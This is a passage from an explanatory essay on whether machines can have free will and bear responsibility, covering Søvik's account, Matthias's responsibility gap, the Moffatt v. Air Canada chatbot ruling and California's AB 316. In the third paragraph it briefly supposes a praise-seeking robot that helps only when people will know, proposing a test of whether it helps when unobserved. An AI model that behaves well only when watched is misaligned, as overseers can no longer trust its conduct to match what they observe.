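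Søvik argues that a robot could go through the same process. Engineers could give it a preference for praise over blame and a memory of how people responded to it. He doesn't think consciousness is needed, because he thinks physical processes in the brain are the causes in people too. In one experiment he cites, people drew cards from two decks. They began to sweat before drawing from the wrong deck several minutes before they could say what was wrong with it. He also imagines a man whose wife complains that he leaves the toilet seat up. Her blame may later lead him to put it down without thinking.

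The people in these examples were conscious, though, and had felt other people's annoyance many times. Søvik admits that someone who had never been conscious would be different. A robot would have no subjective experience and no understanding in the ordinary sense, so he proposes calling its free will and responsibility "non-conscious". That is a large concession, because recognising a reason seems to involve understanding it.

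He replies to Johnson that the designer deserves the blame at first, but that it shifts to the machine as the machine changes itself through experience. Yet a robot built to seek praise might help a child only because people praise it for helping, which is the wrong reason by the standard of Purves and his colleagues. Small children often start this way too, so a fairer test would be whether the robot still helped when it had good evidence that nobody would ever know.

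The van can't pass even the early stages of Søvik's account. He uses a car with a braking rule as an example of the simplest kind of artificial agent, which reacts without comparing alternatives. Nobody can change the van's rule by criticizing it. A user can tell the language model that it was wrong to refuse, and it may agree, but Søvik would ask whether the criticism changed what it did in later conversations about other matters.

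### Who answers for the act

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by Andreas Matthias, argues that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. We hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. The makers and users of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to foresee or control what it does, and the machine is not a person we could blame instead. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

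The van leaves no such gap, because if it had hit the child after its programmer wrote 5 metres instead of 15, an investigator could find the mistake and the person who made it. For learning machines, Søvik answers Matthias by asking what each person should have done with the knowledge and resources they had. Nobody directs a hurricane made worse by global warming, but he thinks powerful governments should have prevented the warming. Similarly, a company that can't predict what its model will do may still be at fault for releasing it without enough testing. Sometimes nobody will have done anything wrong, and Søvik accepts that no one is then to blame for the harm.

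Courts often have to decide who pays without waiting for an answer to these questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had booked flights after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. According to another page on its website, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

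The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. He received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot worked or whether it could have answered differently.

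California has since barred a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still use other defences, for example that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

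Legislators and judges can make such rules without a theory of free will because deciding who should bear a loss is different from deciding who made a free choice. When a delivery driver carelessly injures someone on the job, the employer usually has to pay, even though the driver has as much free will as anyone. The employer chose to send drivers out and can insure against accidents. The same reasons apply to a company that sends out a driverless van. The company could owe compensation even if the van had free will, and a lack of free will in the van would not by itself prove the company careless. Even someone who thinks nobody deserves blame can support a rule that compensates injured people.

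Some legal questions do concern a state of mind. The Singapore judges in the cryptocurrency case had to ask what the programmer knew because the law of mistake made his knowledge decisive. Most serious crimes also require intention, knowledge or recklessness. In such cases, courts have so far looked for a person who had the relevant state of mind. A prosecutor would have to prove that the user meant to deceive the pensioners. A pensioner suing the developer for negligence would have to show that it failed to take reasonable precautions against such requests, but not that the model could have chosen to refuse.
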